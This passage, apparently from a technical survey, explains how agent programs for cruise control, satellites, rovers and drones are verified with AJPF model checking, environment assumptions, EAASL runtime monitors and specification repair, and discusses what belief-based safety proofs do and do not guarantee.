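| Localisation | estimates the rover's position | by reading the code |
| Navigation | drives to the position the agent requests | in 47 simulated runs |
| Agent | chooses the next waypoint or turns back | with AJPF |
| Radiation sensor | classifies each reading as green, orange or red | with a proof by hand |

In the navigation runs, the rover stopped 21 cm from its goal on average and 43 cm away in the worst case. The worst run was outside the navigation software's tolerance, which allowed an error of 25 cm in each of two directions, or at most about 35 cm from the goal. Luckcuck and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the module meets its contract.

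An engineer combines the contracts by showing that the guarantees of the modules that supply an input imply the assumption of the module that receives it. This is easy for the agent, because its only assumption is that the radiation status is green, orange or red, which are the only values the status can take. So if the position is valid and the radiation reading is not negative, the agent's guarantees eventually hold.

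### Did a machine check the joining step?

In all of these studies, people joined the proofs by hand. Dennis and colleagues connect the cruise-control agent to the distance proof in a few sentences of prose. The platoon studies use a short proof and some proof sketches on paper. Luckcuck and colleagues apply their rules manually and omit the soundness proofs because they consider the rules simple. They plan to use an automatic theorem prover later. They also note that the link between a contract and the check of its module is not formal.

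That informal link matters in the rover's case. Under two of its guarantees, the agent commands an inspection at any waypoint it has not yet inspected, and commands a return to the entrance if the radiation status is orange or red. At an uninspected waypoint with a red status, the contract therefore requires two different commands at once. The formulas for AJPF avoid this conflict because they require an inspection only when there is no danger. AJPF therefore confirmed more sensible properties than those in the contract, but the derivation for the whole rover uses the contract.

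The researchers found another mismatch themselves. The `inspect` command in the agent's code does not name a waypoint, so the agent could skip waypoint 4 and still satisfy that waypoint's formula by inspecting waypoint 5. The researchers added a second set of formulas about which waypoints the agent believes it has inspected.

One way to avoid such mismatches is to keep everything in a single logic. Kamali and colleagues compare their work with that of Andreas Müller and others, who write every component and its contract in the logic of KeYmaera X, KeYmaera's successor, so that the same prover can check how the parts fit together. But an engineer would have to translate the agent's plans into that logic, and the proof would then apply to the translation rather than the code that runs in the car.

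It takes less work to use a prover for only the last step and assume the other tools' results, as was done with the Logics Workbench for the search robot. For the cruise control, the assumptions would be the distance theorem and the statement that the agent accelerates only when it believes `safe`. Even with the further assumption that `safe` is always correct and on time, the prover could not derive that the cars never collide, because the assumptions don't rule out the agent holding its speed when the gap is too small.

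## What did the satellite study prove, and what did the checking cost?

The search robot was a simple program written to illustrate the method. The satellite agent came from a research project on controlling spacecraft with agents, and its programmers wrote and tested it before anyone tried to verify it. It is therefore a better test of how the method works on code that was not written with verification in mind.

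### The satellite and its thrusters

The satellites fly in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km above the ground. Each one circles the Earth in roughly 90 minutes and is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so operators cannot supervise every manoeuvre. Dennis and colleagues gave each satellite's agent the task of moving to a position in a formation and staying there. Each satellite has three thrusters, with two fuel lines per thruster.

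To reach its position, the agent requests a route and sends the command to follow it. Once it believes it has arrived, it starts a routine that holds the satellite in place. If a thruster breaks while using its first fuel line, the agent switches to the second. If the second line fails too, the agent aborts by dropping its goal, informing the leader and switching off the thrusters.

The programmers tested all this in simulation and on model satellites in a laboratory. In the simulation, an extra program called the "gremlin" caused hardware failures at chosen moments. In the laboratory, the testers could move the satellites off course by hand.

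### Getting into position

The proofs about a single satellite use up to four assumptions, which appear here in slightly shortened form:

| Assumption | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Planning succeeds | □(A request_route → ◇B have_plan) | whenever the agent requests a route, it eventually believes it has one |
| Plan execution succeeds | □(A execute → ◇B in_position) | whenever it follows a route, it eventually believes it has arrived |
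| Changing the line works | □(A change_line → ◇¬B broken) | whenever it changes a thruster's fuel line, it eventually stops believing that the thruster is broken |
| No irreparable breaks | □(B broken → □¬B aborted) | once it believes a thruster is broken, it never believes it has aborted because of thruster failure |

The first check, which left out thruster failures, showed that under the first two assumptions the agent eventually believes it is holding the middle position in a line. The assumptions alone don't guarantee this, because the agent still has to request the route, follow it and start the holding routine. If a programmer deleted the request, both assumptions would hold automatically, but the satellite would never move and the checker would return a counterexample.

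The check could still miss some mistakes. Neither `have_plan` nor `in_position` is on the list of inputs, so the agent adds both beliefs itself. If a bug stopped it from adding `in_position` on arrival, every run where it followed a route would violate the second assumption. The checker would ignore those runs and report success. An assumption about the input `close_to` would not hide this bug.

The next check allowed all three thrusters to break. The agent isn't guaranteed to reach its position in that case, so the property is weaker and requires only that the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. One report of a broken thruster satisfies this, whatever the agent does next, so the check proves nothing about repairs. For runs without such a report, the conclusion is the same as in the first check.

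A third check covered repairs, but only to the x thruster. Under all four assumptions, the agent eventually believes that it is holding its position.

### An assumption about the agent itself

The fourth assumption is about the software being checked, although it looks like a statement about the hardware. The agent adds the belief `aborted` when it decides to give up, so Dennis and colleagues assumed that the agent never gives up after a break.

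This doesn't show whether the satellite reaches its position, because an agent can fail without giving up. If a programmer deleted the plan that changes the fuel line, and the agent then waited forever for a repair, all four assumptions could still hold, and the checker would return that run as a counterexample.

However, the check can't detect an agent that gives up too easily. Suppose the agent aborted at every break and never tried the second fuel line. Every run with a break would violate the fourth assumption, so the checker would ignore it. In the remaining runs nothing breaks, and the satellite reaches its position as before. The property would hold for this agent too, so the proof does not show that the agent ever repairs a thruster.

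Adding an assumption about the hardware, for example that the x thruster is using its first fuel line whenever it is reported broken, would make the test stricter. An agent that aborted after such a report would then violate the property.

### The leader and the formation

The leader assigns positions to four satellites and waits for their reports. A line has only three positions, so one satellite is spare. The proofs assume that whenever the leader has given a satellite a position, the leader eventually receives a report that the satellite is holding that position. Under this assumption, Dennis and colleagues proved that the leader eventually believes the line is complete. They also proved that a leader that changes formations eventually believes the satellites form a square, and that whenever it believes this, it later believes they form a line.

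They also checked two safety properties: the leader never gives one satellite two positions, and it never gives two satellites the same position. As printed, the formula for the first property only rules out giving a satellite the left, middle and right positions all at once, so a leader that gave it both left and middle would pass. Replacing an "and" with an "or" would correct this.

The leader can also rearrange the formation when a satellite drops out, but none of the checks cover this part of its program because they supply no messages about aborts.

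Dennis and colleagues proved that a satellite that follows the leader reports holding its position only when it believes it is. They also proved that it eventually sends this report if planning and plan execution succeed. If the radio link is reliable, these results support the assumption about the leader's messages, though the check covered only the middle position in a line.

| What they checked | Inputs | States | Time |
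|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, no failures | 2 | 33 | 12 s |
| Satellite, x thruster may break | 4 | 2,754 | 9 min 4 s |
| Satellite, any thruster may break | 8 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Follower eventually reports to the leader | 4 | 602 | 5 min 33 s |
| Leader completes a line | 4 | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader never gives two satellites the same position | 4 | 2,751 | 26 min 47 s |
| Leader completes a square | 4 | 1,892 | 29 min 58 s |
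| Leader changes from square to line | 4 | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

These figures are from the paper published in 2014 and were measured on a dual-core laptop with 8 GB of memory. Some differ from those in Dennis and colleagues' 2013 preprint, which lists 2,890 states and 7 min 19 s for the satellite with one fallible thruster.

The longest check in the table took nearly 400 times as long as the first, but it was one of the least informative. For runs without a broken thruster, it reached the same conclusion as the first check.

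### Faults that testing had missed

Model checking revealed that the satellite's program did not properly handle some situations in which information changed very quickly. In one, the agent had already aborted when it received a report that another thruster was broken. In another, the agent had repaired a thruster and then received a report that the same thruster was broken again. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases that take up only four lines of the final program. Neither the simulation nor the laboratory tests had found the errors.

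Both sequences could happen in orbit. In the first, two thrusters might fail shortly after each other. The second would occur whenever switching fuel lines failed to restore the pressure, because the abstraction layer would then add the fact `broken` again.

The tests probably missed these cases because a tester had to choose when the gremlin would strike. To trigger the first error, the tester would have had to think of breaking a second thruster just after an abort, which the model checker tries automatically.

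### Why the checks took so long

Luckcuck and colleagues point out that these checks do not slow the agent down in operation, because they take place before it goes into service. But an engineer who has to wait an hour after every change to the program will check it less often.

The amount of computation depends partly on the number of inputs. The first satellite check has two inputs, which give 4 possible input sets, and the largest has eight, which give 256. The number of states does not grow in exact proportion to the number of input sets, partly because the checks also test different properties.

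The time per state also varied widely, from about 0.06 seconds for the single-lane cruise-control agent to 0.3 seconds for the satellite with three fallible thrusters and 1.2 seconds for the leader that changes from square to line. The leader's check therefore took almost as long as the largest satellite check, though it had only a fifth as many states.

Dennis and colleagues attribute such differences to the logical rules that an agent evaluates as it reasons. The leader, for instance, uses rules to work out whether every position has a satellite. The effect is clearest for the search robot, which uses rules to find unchecked squares:

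| Grid | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 52 | 31 s |
| 4 × 4 | 87 | 1 min 38 s |
| 5 × 5 | 132 | 4 min 48 s |
| 6 × 6 | 187 | 14 min 6 s |

Checking the largest grid involves fewer than four times as many states as checking the smallest, but takes 27 times as long. Dennis and colleagues attribute this to the inefficient implementation of Gwendolen, so a better interpreter could save much of the time without any change to the method.

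Long assumptions are a third problem because they enlarge the property automaton. Conditions for the satellite's y and z thrusters made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time.

### Handing the states to SPIN

Having SPIN, a faster tool, verify the property could shorten these checks. To export the program's states, AJPF numbers them and records, for each one, which of the relevant statements about beliefs, goals and actions are true and which states can follow. A simple translation turns this record into a program for SPIN, with one labelled block per state and a jump to each possible successor.

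In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* (2018), Dennis, Fisher and Webster measured the effect with a version of the satellite leader. They started with the basic property that the leader never believes something bad has happened, then added up to five assumptions, such as satellite 1 always reporting back after receiving its position.

| Assumptions | AJPF alone | Generating the states for SPIN | SPIN itself |
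|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
| 1 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 4 s | 5 s |
| 2 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s |
| 3 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 18 s | 11 s |
| 4 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| 5 | failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

For a single property, exporting to SPIN saves almost nothing. But with five assumptions, AJPF ran out of stack memory while building the property automaton, whereas SPIN finished in 24 seconds.

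The table also shows that generating the states gets slower with each added assumption, even though AJPF checks no property during that step. The extra time goes into repeatedly re-evaluating every statement that the property mentions. This re-evaluation, rather than the automaton, is the main reason longer properties take more time.

Exporting saves time when an engineer checks several properties of the same program. The states generated for the last row include everything needed for the other rows, so an engineer could generate them once, in about 22 minutes, and check all six properties with roughly one more minute of SPIN time. AJPF alone took about 80 minutes for the first five.

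Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013) wrote in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* that the export improves efficiency, but the later paper says only that it potentially does. The later paper also describes two drawbacks. First, AJPF can no longer abandon a branch once a liveness property is satisfied, because another property may need the rest of that branch. Second, if a regulator has to approve the verification tools, it also has to approve SPIN.

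Another idea is slicing, which removes the parts of a program that cannot affect the property being checked. For a property about repairs, a slicer might remove plans that only send messages. The 2014 satellite paper lists slicing among the improvements in progress, but Dennis and colleagues had not yet tried it in AJPF when they wrote the export study. They expected it to combine badly with exporting, because each property needs its own slice, while the export is most useful when many properties share one model.

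### Newer tools, same bottleneck

The most recent detailed timings for agent programs appear to come from Yang and Holvoet's *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024). They translated programs in another agent language, vGOAL, into models for two other checkers, NuSMV and Storm. In their example, three warehouse robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off station.

With one delivery per robot, the model had as few as 1,799 states, and the whole process took about a minute and a half. With three deliveries each, it had 45,743 states, which took almost seven hours to generate on a 2020 laptop. The check then took 24 minutes in NuSMV and 36 minutes in Storm. The computer was newer than the one in the satellite study and the language was different, but generating the states still took over 90% of the time.

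Yang and Holvoet also propose a quicker search for errors. It checks each robot alone, and then all three together for every combination of one delivery per robot. For the largest example, this replaces one model with eleven small ones and cuts the time to generate states from almost seven hours to 24 minutes. An error in any of the small models means the full system has one too, but the full system can still be faulty if all eleven pass. For example, two robots might get in each other's way only when one starts its second delivery while the other is still on its first.

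They also cite an older comparison in which SPIN took 65 seconds to verify a property and AJPF took 9 hours. SPIN presumably started with a compact model. Exporting a model from AJPF can't save as much time, because AJPF first has to run the program to produce the model.

### How likely is success?

The satellite proofs assume that plan execution always succeeds, which nobody could guarantee for real hardware. Dennis and colleagues would prefer theorems that allow for some failures. For example, a theorem could assume that sensor readings and actions are each reliable in 98% of cases, and conclude that in 97% of cases the agent never comes to believe it is in a bad state. The export to PRISM is a step in this direction. AJPF labels each branch with its probability, and PRISM calculates how likely a property is to hold.

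Dennis and colleagues tried this with an unmanned aircraft whose sensor detects an approaching aircraft with probability 0.9. Using AJPF alone, they proved that the agent eventually takes evasive action if it believes a collision is coming. Using PRISM, they calculated that the agent takes evasive action with probability 0.9 when a collision really threatens. Together, the results show that failures to evade in this example come from the sensor, not from the agent's decisions.

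The answer of 0.9 follows directly from the set-up, so the example mainly tests the translation. The example was also small. Its largest version had 408 states, which AJPF generated in 19 seconds. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) uses a different export to PRISM and has an example with 44 states.

Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016) instead simplified the agent language, in *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*. In their language, LISA, goals are no longer separate from beliefs, and the agent runs all applicable plans in parallel, so it doesn't have to choose which event to deal with first. They argue that if sensor events and the results of actions are statistically independent, a LISA agent's decisions can be modelled as a Markov chain, in which the current state fixes the probabilities of the next.

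The probability of failure can depend heavily on whether sensor misses are independent. Suppose the aircraft's sensor has two chances to detect the other aircraft and misses it 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the sensor fails both times with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the misses all come from the 10% of flights on which the sensor is faulty throughout, the probability is 10%. An unrestricted environment covers both cases, but checking in one can only show that a double miss is possible, not how likely it is.

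The PRISM export produces Markov chains, so the engineer has to give every branch a probability, even when nobody knows how often the event happens. Markov decision processes avoid this by combining random steps with choices that have no probabilities. For example, an engineer could give the sensor a probability of 0.9 and leave the behaviour of other aircraft unrestricted. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check such models with Storm, including versions that use a range, such as 85% to 95%, instead of an exact probability.

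## What happens when an environment assumption turns out to be false?

Deleting combinations of inputs makes the check faster, but the check no longer covers those combinations. Ferrando and colleagues give the example of an imaginary cruise control that crashes whenever the driver presses both pedals at once. The engineer assumes that drivers never do this and deletes the input sets in which both pedals are pressed. The check succeeds because the fault appears only in the deleted cases, but the system still crashes when a real driver presses both pedals.

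They keep the assumption but test it while the system runs. The engineer describes the environment once, and their tools turn this description into two programs, the restricted environment for the model checker and a runtime monitor that reports any event the description does not allow. Since both programs come from the same description, the monitor should test exactly the assumptions behind the proof.

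The researchers have not yet proved that the generated environment always matches its description. However, when generated without any constraints, it produced the same number of states as an unrestricted environment written by hand.

### Three kinds of constraint

The small language for these descriptions is called EAASL (Environment Assumptions for Autonomous Systems Language). In earlier versions of the method, engineers had to write the assumptions in the monitor's own notation, which people without a background in formal verification found hard to use. An EAASL file names the agent and lists its input facts, its actions and the constraints. There are three kinds of constraint:

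| Kind | Example | Effect on the generated environment |
|---|---|---|
| when | when the car believes `driver_accelerates`, it believes `safe` | it never supplies `driver_accelerates` without `safe` |
| before | the rover believes `actuator_ready(wheels)` before believing `movement_completed` | it holds back `movement_completed` until it has supplied `actuator_ready(wheels)` at least once |
| cause | the action `control_mast(open)` causes the rover to believe `mast(open)` | right after this action, it supplies only sets that contain `mast(open)` |

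A "when" constraint shortens the list of sets for every draw. For the car, 8 of the 16 sets contain `driver_accelerates`, and 4 of those lack `safe`. Assuming that the driver accelerates only when it is safe removes these 4 and leaves 12. Assuming that the driver also never presses both pedals removes the 2 remaining sets that contain both pedal facts, which leaves 10. The environment program then draws a number from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 16.

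A "before" constraint depends on the past, so the environment program has to record, using a yes-or-no variable, whether the earlier fact has arrived. This variable becomes part of the state that the checker stores.

A "cause" constraint depends on the agent's last action. It is stronger than assuming that an action eventually succeeds, because it requires the result at the next draw. A real mast takes time to open, so this constraint is realistic only if the rover does nothing else while it opens.

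### How much work the constraints save

Ferrando and colleagues tried EAASL on the cruise control and on a simulated Curiosity rover that patrols four waypoints. For the car, they checked the property from Dennis's keynote that requires a safe gap or braking. For the rover, they checked that whenever the rover believes it is patrolling waypoint a with its mast open and arm closed, it eventually believes it is patrolling waypoint b with its mast closed and arm open.

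| System | Environment | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | unrestricted | 7,378 | 12 min 7 s |
| Cruise control | restricted | 2,947 | 4 min 33 s |
| Rover | unrestricted | unknown | ran out of memory |
| Rover | restricted | 10,438 | 51 s |

The constraints cut the time for the car by more than half, and the rover check produced a result only with them. The rover has eight input facts, which give 256 possible sets. Two "when" constraints, which forbid either the mast or the arm from being open and closed at once, reduce these to 144. Three "before" and four "cause" constraints remove more, depending on what has already happened.

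The figures for the car differ between publications, but the savings are similar. The first experiment, from 2018, used the two rules that leave 10 of the 16 input sets. Removing the other six sets cut the number of states by almost two thirds, from 949 to 355, and the time from almost 19 minutes to less than 5.

The 2021 experiment kept the rule that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, but replaced the rule about both pedals with a "before" constraint, under which the car believes `driver_accelerates` before it believes `at_speed_limit`. Ferrando and colleagues explain that a car has to accelerate to reach the speed limit. But `driver_accelerates` means that the driver is pressing the pedal, so the assumption is false if the software brings the car up to the limit while the driver leaves the pedals alone. The proof therefore does not cover this very common use of cruise control,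 and the monitor would report a violation.

EAASL can express what the researchers probably meant, because a "before" constraint can also begin with an action. The engineer would write that the car performs `accelerate` before it believes `at_speed_limit`.

### How the monitor follows events

The compiler translates an EAASL file into a trace expression, which is a formula for a set of allowed event sequences. An event is the arrival of a fact, the removal of a fact, or an action by the agent. In a trace expression, a colon means "and then", and ∨ means "or". Other operators include |, which lets two sequences mix in any order, and ∧, which requires the events to satisfy two expressions at once.

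Take the rule that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. Write `+safe` when the fact arrives, `-safe` when it disappears, and `acc` for `driver_accelerates`. Slightly simplified, the trace expression is:

- `Neither = (+safe : Safe) ∨ (-safe : Neither) ∨ (-acc : Neither)`
- `Safe = (+acc : Both) ∨ (-safe : Neither) ∨ (+safe : Safe) ∨ (-acc : Safe)`
- `Both = (-acc : Safe) ∨ (+safe : Both) ∨ (+acc : Both)`

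Each line describes a situation, named after the facts that are present. It lists the events allowed in that situation and the situation that follows each one. The monitor remembers only the current situation. When an event arrives, it looks for a match on the corresponding line and moves on, or reports a violation if there is none:

| Event | Current situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the gap becomes safe (`+safe`) | `Neither` | moves to `Safe` |
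| the driver presses the accelerator (`+acc`) | `Safe` | moves to `Both` |
| the gap becomes unsafe (`-safe`) | `Both` | violation |

This violation could happen on any busy road. The car in front brakes, and the gap becomes unsafe while the driver's foot is still on the accelerator. To satisfy the rule, the driver would have to lift the foot before then. An engineer might regard "the driver accelerates only when it is safe" as a harmless simplification in the model checker's environment, but the monitor would show how often real drivers break it.

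The monitor can also raise a false alarm because it receives events one at a time, whereas the model checker's environment supplies a set of events at once. If the gap becomes safe at the same moment as the driver presses the pedal, the resulting set is allowed. But if the abstraction layer sends `+acc` before `+safe`, the monitor finds no match for `+acc` in the situation `Neither`.

The trace expressions that come from EAASL never grow as the monitor works through them, so the time per event doesn't depend on how long the system has been running. On a laptop, the monitor took about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the car, in which time a car at 30 m/s travels 1.5 cm. It took about 0.68 milliseconds per event for the rover, and memory use hardly changed in either case.

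### Two violations in simulation

To test the monitor, Ferrando and colleagues rewrote the cruise-control agent so that it no longer overruled the driver. The braking property is false for this agent in an unrestricted environment, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe gap can prevent the car from ever braking. It is true if the driver accelerates only when it is safe, so the check in the restricted environment succeeded. In a motorway simulation, however, accelerating when the gap was unsafe could cause a crash. The monitor logged the violation as the acceleration took place.

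The monitor worked as intended, but it only wrote a message. To prevent the crash, another component would have had to react to that message in time.

For the rover, the researchers made the mast fail to open after the agent commanded it to. The "cause" constraint requires the next relevant event after `control_mast(open)` to be the arrival of `mast(open)`. That fact never arrived, but the monitor reported nothing until the agent gave its next command, to turn the rover 45 degrees to the right. The constraint has no time limit, so until then the mast could simply have been slow. If the agent had waited for the mast instead, the monitor would never have reported a violation.

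A timeout would solve this, but the engineer would have to know how long a working mast can take. Without such a limit, the observed events alone can never refute a liveness assumption.

### What a monitor can miss

The car's monitor receives the same facts as the agent. If a faulty sensor makes the abstraction layer report `safe` when the gap is too small, both get the wrong fact, and the monitor detects nothing unusual. It therefore can't test whether `safe` is correct, which is the assumption that matters most for avoiding collisions. That would take a second source of information, such as another distance sensor. Likewise, the search robot's monitor could not detect whether an undiscovered person had moved to another square.

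*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends that monitors distinguish conditions that hold from those that are violated and those that are unknown, for instance because data are missing or out of date. Otherwise an engineer may take the absence of an alarm as proof that an assumption holds. The paper also points out that periodic checks cannot protect an assumption that can fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action. For example, a sensor that checks ten times a second whether a path is clear provides no information about the time between checks.

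Some violations are harmless. A driver who presses both pedals breaks an assumption, but the agent may still brake correctly. Ferrando and colleagues leave open how to tell dangerous violations from acceptable ones. The proof doesn't automatically apply again once the driver releases the pedals, because the violation may have put the agent into a state that the model checker never explored.

### What to do after an alarm

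Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, distinguish alarms during testing from alarms in service. During testing, the developer can correct the assumption, generate a new environment and monitor, and rerun the model checker and the tests, repeating this until the tests produce no more violations. In service, the system has to either hand control to a human or a failsafe system, or work out whether its current situation is safe.

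Each of these responses takes time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends that engineers specify, for every monitored assumption, the signal and how often it arrives, the alarm threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the event. The paper adds that monitors can fail, so their failures also need a planned response.

In practice, the system often calls a human. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports a survey in which 34 respondents could choose several ways of handling violations and errors. Notifying a human operator accounted for 30% of the answers, handing over control for 20%, and autonomous action for 16%. A notification may be enough for a slow rover with an operator nearby, but it would be little use in a car half a second from a collision.

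Stopping is not always safe either, as *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* notes. A rover can usually stop safely, but a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight.

Runtime enforcement goes further than monitoring by changing what the system does. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes it as ensuring that the system's outputs follow the specification while it runs. For the car, an enforcer could block the command to accelerate whenever `safe` is absent. But the enforcer controls only the car's own outputs, so it cannot make a broken mast open or another driver keep a distance.

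It therefore seems sensible to prove the most important safety properties without any assumptions about the inputs. For example, the result about when the original cruise-control agent accelerates still holds if the driver presses both pedals. The engineer can restrict the environment only for properties whose failure would be less serious or that have a reliable fallback. The fallback could be a very small agent, like the inspection robot's single-plan safety agent, since such an agent is easy to check in an unrestricted environment.

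### Drawing conclusions before the failure

A monitor can warn earlier if it contains a model of how the system behaves. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, give the example of a water heater. The water temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is on, up to 100, and falls by 10 to 20 degrees per step while it is off, down to 0. A fault switches the heater off permanently. The monitor receives only the temperature and the command to switch on, and the requirement is that the water eventually reaches 100 degrees after this command.

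Suppose the temperature rises from 0 to 20 and then falls to 10. A monitor without the model can't reach a verdict, because the water might still get hot later. With the model, the monitor can conclude that the heater has a fault, since only a fault switches the heater off, and that the water will never reach 100 degrees.

If the requirement is to reach 100 degrees within seven steps, the monitor can also report a failure before the deadline. When the temperature is below 40 degrees after four steps, the requirement cannot be met, because even the fastest heating adds only 60 degrees in the remaining three.

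After each observation, this kind of monitor asks two questions about the runs that fit both the model and everything observed so far:

| Does some run satisfy the requirement? | Does some run violate it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | inconclusive |
| yes | no | true, if the model is correct |
| no | yes | false, if the model is correct |
| no | no | out of model |

In the last case no run fits the observations, so the model must be wrong. The monitor generated from EAASL reports only this case. Cimatti and colleagues' monitor also gives a verdict on the requirement and can infer things it does not observe, such as the fault, but it needs more computation. Their simplest version calls a model checker twice after every observation, and the problem grows each time, so they developed faster versions.

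*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) combines the same two tasks for a rover in a simulated nuclear store. The tool rejects any event that the rover's design model does not allow. If the event is allowed, the tool checks whether the model still leaves the outcome open. After a dangerous radiation reading, the model requires the rover to return and abort, so the tool could report, two events before the abort, that the mission would not be completed. Eight events before the end of a normal mission, it reported that the rover would visit every waypoint.

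These predictions all depend on the rover following its model. When the rover departed from the model by continuing after a red reading, the tool detected the problem only at the first forbidden event, with no advance warning. Monitoring can also be slow. The rover's monitor needed less than 2 milliseconds per event, but an artificial model with 200 densely connected states took about 700 milliseconds per event, after more than six minutes of preparation.

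Predicting that an assumption itself will fail requires a model of the physical world. Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues, in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, built such a monitor for drones. It repeatedly simulates the rest of the flight from the current position, wind and route, and the response depends on the result:

- If the drone will pass through the target area but far from its centre, it tries that location again.
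- If it will miss the area completely, it skips the location and flies to the next.
- If it will drift too far from its planned path, it aborts the mission and lands.

In a simulated patrol of three locations, the researchers gradually increased the wind. On the second flight from A to B, the monitor predicted an error of more than 100 metres, and the drone calculated new routes until one led to B. After the second visit to C, the wind was too strong, and the drone received a command to return to its launch point. The monitor can only predict problems that develop gradually and that the flight model includes, so it would not warn of a sudden motor failure.

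The same researchers also use monitors to find "silent failures". A drone's task has the form "if the assumptions hold, the drone achieves its goals", so the task counts as satisfied whenever an assumption is false, even if the drone doesn't achieve its goals. For example, a drone might photograph a search area while tilted, miss part of the ground, and still report success. Their monitor therefore records whether the drone stayed near its target and tilted by less than about 3 degrees while taking each photograph.

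### Repairing the assumption

Some systems can revise a false assumption and keep operating. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mine pump. The pump must run after the water gets high, to prevent flooding, and stay off after methane appears, to prevent an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other.

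A separate program, called a shield, replaces any command that would break the rules. When an assumption fails, the system goes through these steps:

1. A checker detects the violation and pauses normal operation.
2. A learning program weakens the assumption so that it allows what has just happened.
3. Another program tests whether a controller could still follow all the rules. If none could, the learning program weakens a rule as well.
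4. The system builds a new shield from the revised specification.

For the mine, the repaired rule requires the pump to run after high water only if there is no methane. In the tests, a fixed shield for the original rules worked during training but failed every evaluation in which the assumption could be false. The adaptive shield succeeded in all of them. But success meant following the repaired rules, so a mine that flooded because of persistent methane could still count as a success.

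Logic alone also doesn't determine which rule to give up. Letting the pump run despite the methane would remove the contradiction too, but could cause an explosion. So an engineer would probably want to rank the rules in advance.

A crude repair can weaken a specification more than necessary. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) gives the example of an arbiter, a component that controls access to a shared data bus. The original specification assumed that the arbiter is always active. After a violation, an existing repair method dropped both this assumption and one of the system's guarantees. Assuming only that the arbiter is active whenever it grants access would have preserved all the guarantees. *INPROVF* (2025) uses large language models to repair robot controllers after similar violations.

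These methods generate the controller or shield from the specification, so they can replace either one during operation. Programmers write Gwendolen agents by hand, however. If an assumption fails, an engineer can weaken it in the EAASL file, but the old proof does not cover the larger environment, so AJPF has to check the agent again. This takes several minutes for the cruise control. If the property no longer holds, a programmer has to change the plans. The car needs a safe fallback in the meantime.

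## What does a proof about an agent's beliefs say about safety?

AJPF can prove that the cruise-control agent accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe. A passenger would rather have a proof that the car never hits anything, but the Liverpool group chose to prove statements about the agent's beliefs and argues that such statements are the right ones to prove about a decision-maker.

### Two formulas for "nothing bad"

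Engineers normally write safety as □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace this with a statement about the agent:

□B ¬bad

At every moment, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening. In the same way, the liveness property ◇good becomes ◇B good. In words, they describe the safety formula as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but that is a different formula, □¬B bad. The two give different results when the agent has no information:

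| What the agent believes at some moment | □B ¬bad | □¬B bad |
|---|---|---|
| nothing bad is happening | not violated | not violated |
| neither one thing nor the other | violated | not violated |
| something bad is happening | violated | violated |

If a sensor goes dead and no facts arrive, a car that must not accelerate while it believes the gap is unsafe could still accelerate. The cruise-control agent avoids this because it must believe `safe` before accelerating. This requirement is more cautious, but a dead sensor can then leave the agent waiting forever.

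*Verifying autonomous systems* adds a rule about choices, which should hold at every moment:

B(φ → ◇bad) → ¬I φ

An agent should not intend to achieve something if it believes that doing so would eventually lead to something bad. A Gwendolen agent stores only simple facts, so it cannot hold such a prediction. The programmer has to turn the prediction into a fact, such as "this route is unsafe". AJPF can then check that the agent never intends to take a route it believes to be unsafe.

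### Why check choices instead of effects?

The first reason in *Verifying autonomous systems* is practical. Nobody can model the real world precisely enough to say for certain what an action will do. For example, gas escaping from a broken fuel line can push a satellite off its path, so no proof about the agent can guarantee that the satellite stays on it. Whether the agent notices the problem depends on the sensors, but AJPF can show that once the agent does notice, it forms the intention to return.

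The second reason comes from how we judge people. We consider their behaviour safe if they take account of all the information they have and competently choose the option they think safest. When regulators certify an aircraft, they usually assume that a pilot with the right information and abilities will try to keep it safe, and they rarely analyse the pilot's choices further. For an agent, engineers can replace this assumption with a proof.

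The article also separates deliberate from accidental danger. It calls a robot "innocent" if it causes harm because its beliefs were not accurate enough, but not if it knew about the danger and went ahead anyway. For a Gwendolen agent, "deliberate" means only that the belief about the danger was in its memory when it chose the plan, which an accident investigator could check if the system keeps a record. The harm is the same either way, but the distinction helps the engineer, who has to fix the sensing if the danger was accidental and the plans if it was deliberate.

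### How an unsafe agent can pass

If a faulty distance sensor makes the abstraction layer report `safe`, the agent can cause a crash without violating its property, because it believed `safe`.

An agent can also pass vacuously. If nothing in the program ever adds `unsafe`, then □¬B unsafe is true whatever happens on the road. The stronger formula is false for this agent, but true for one that starts with the belief that nothing is unsafe and never drops it. An agent that makes no predictions likewise satisfies the rule about choices automatically.

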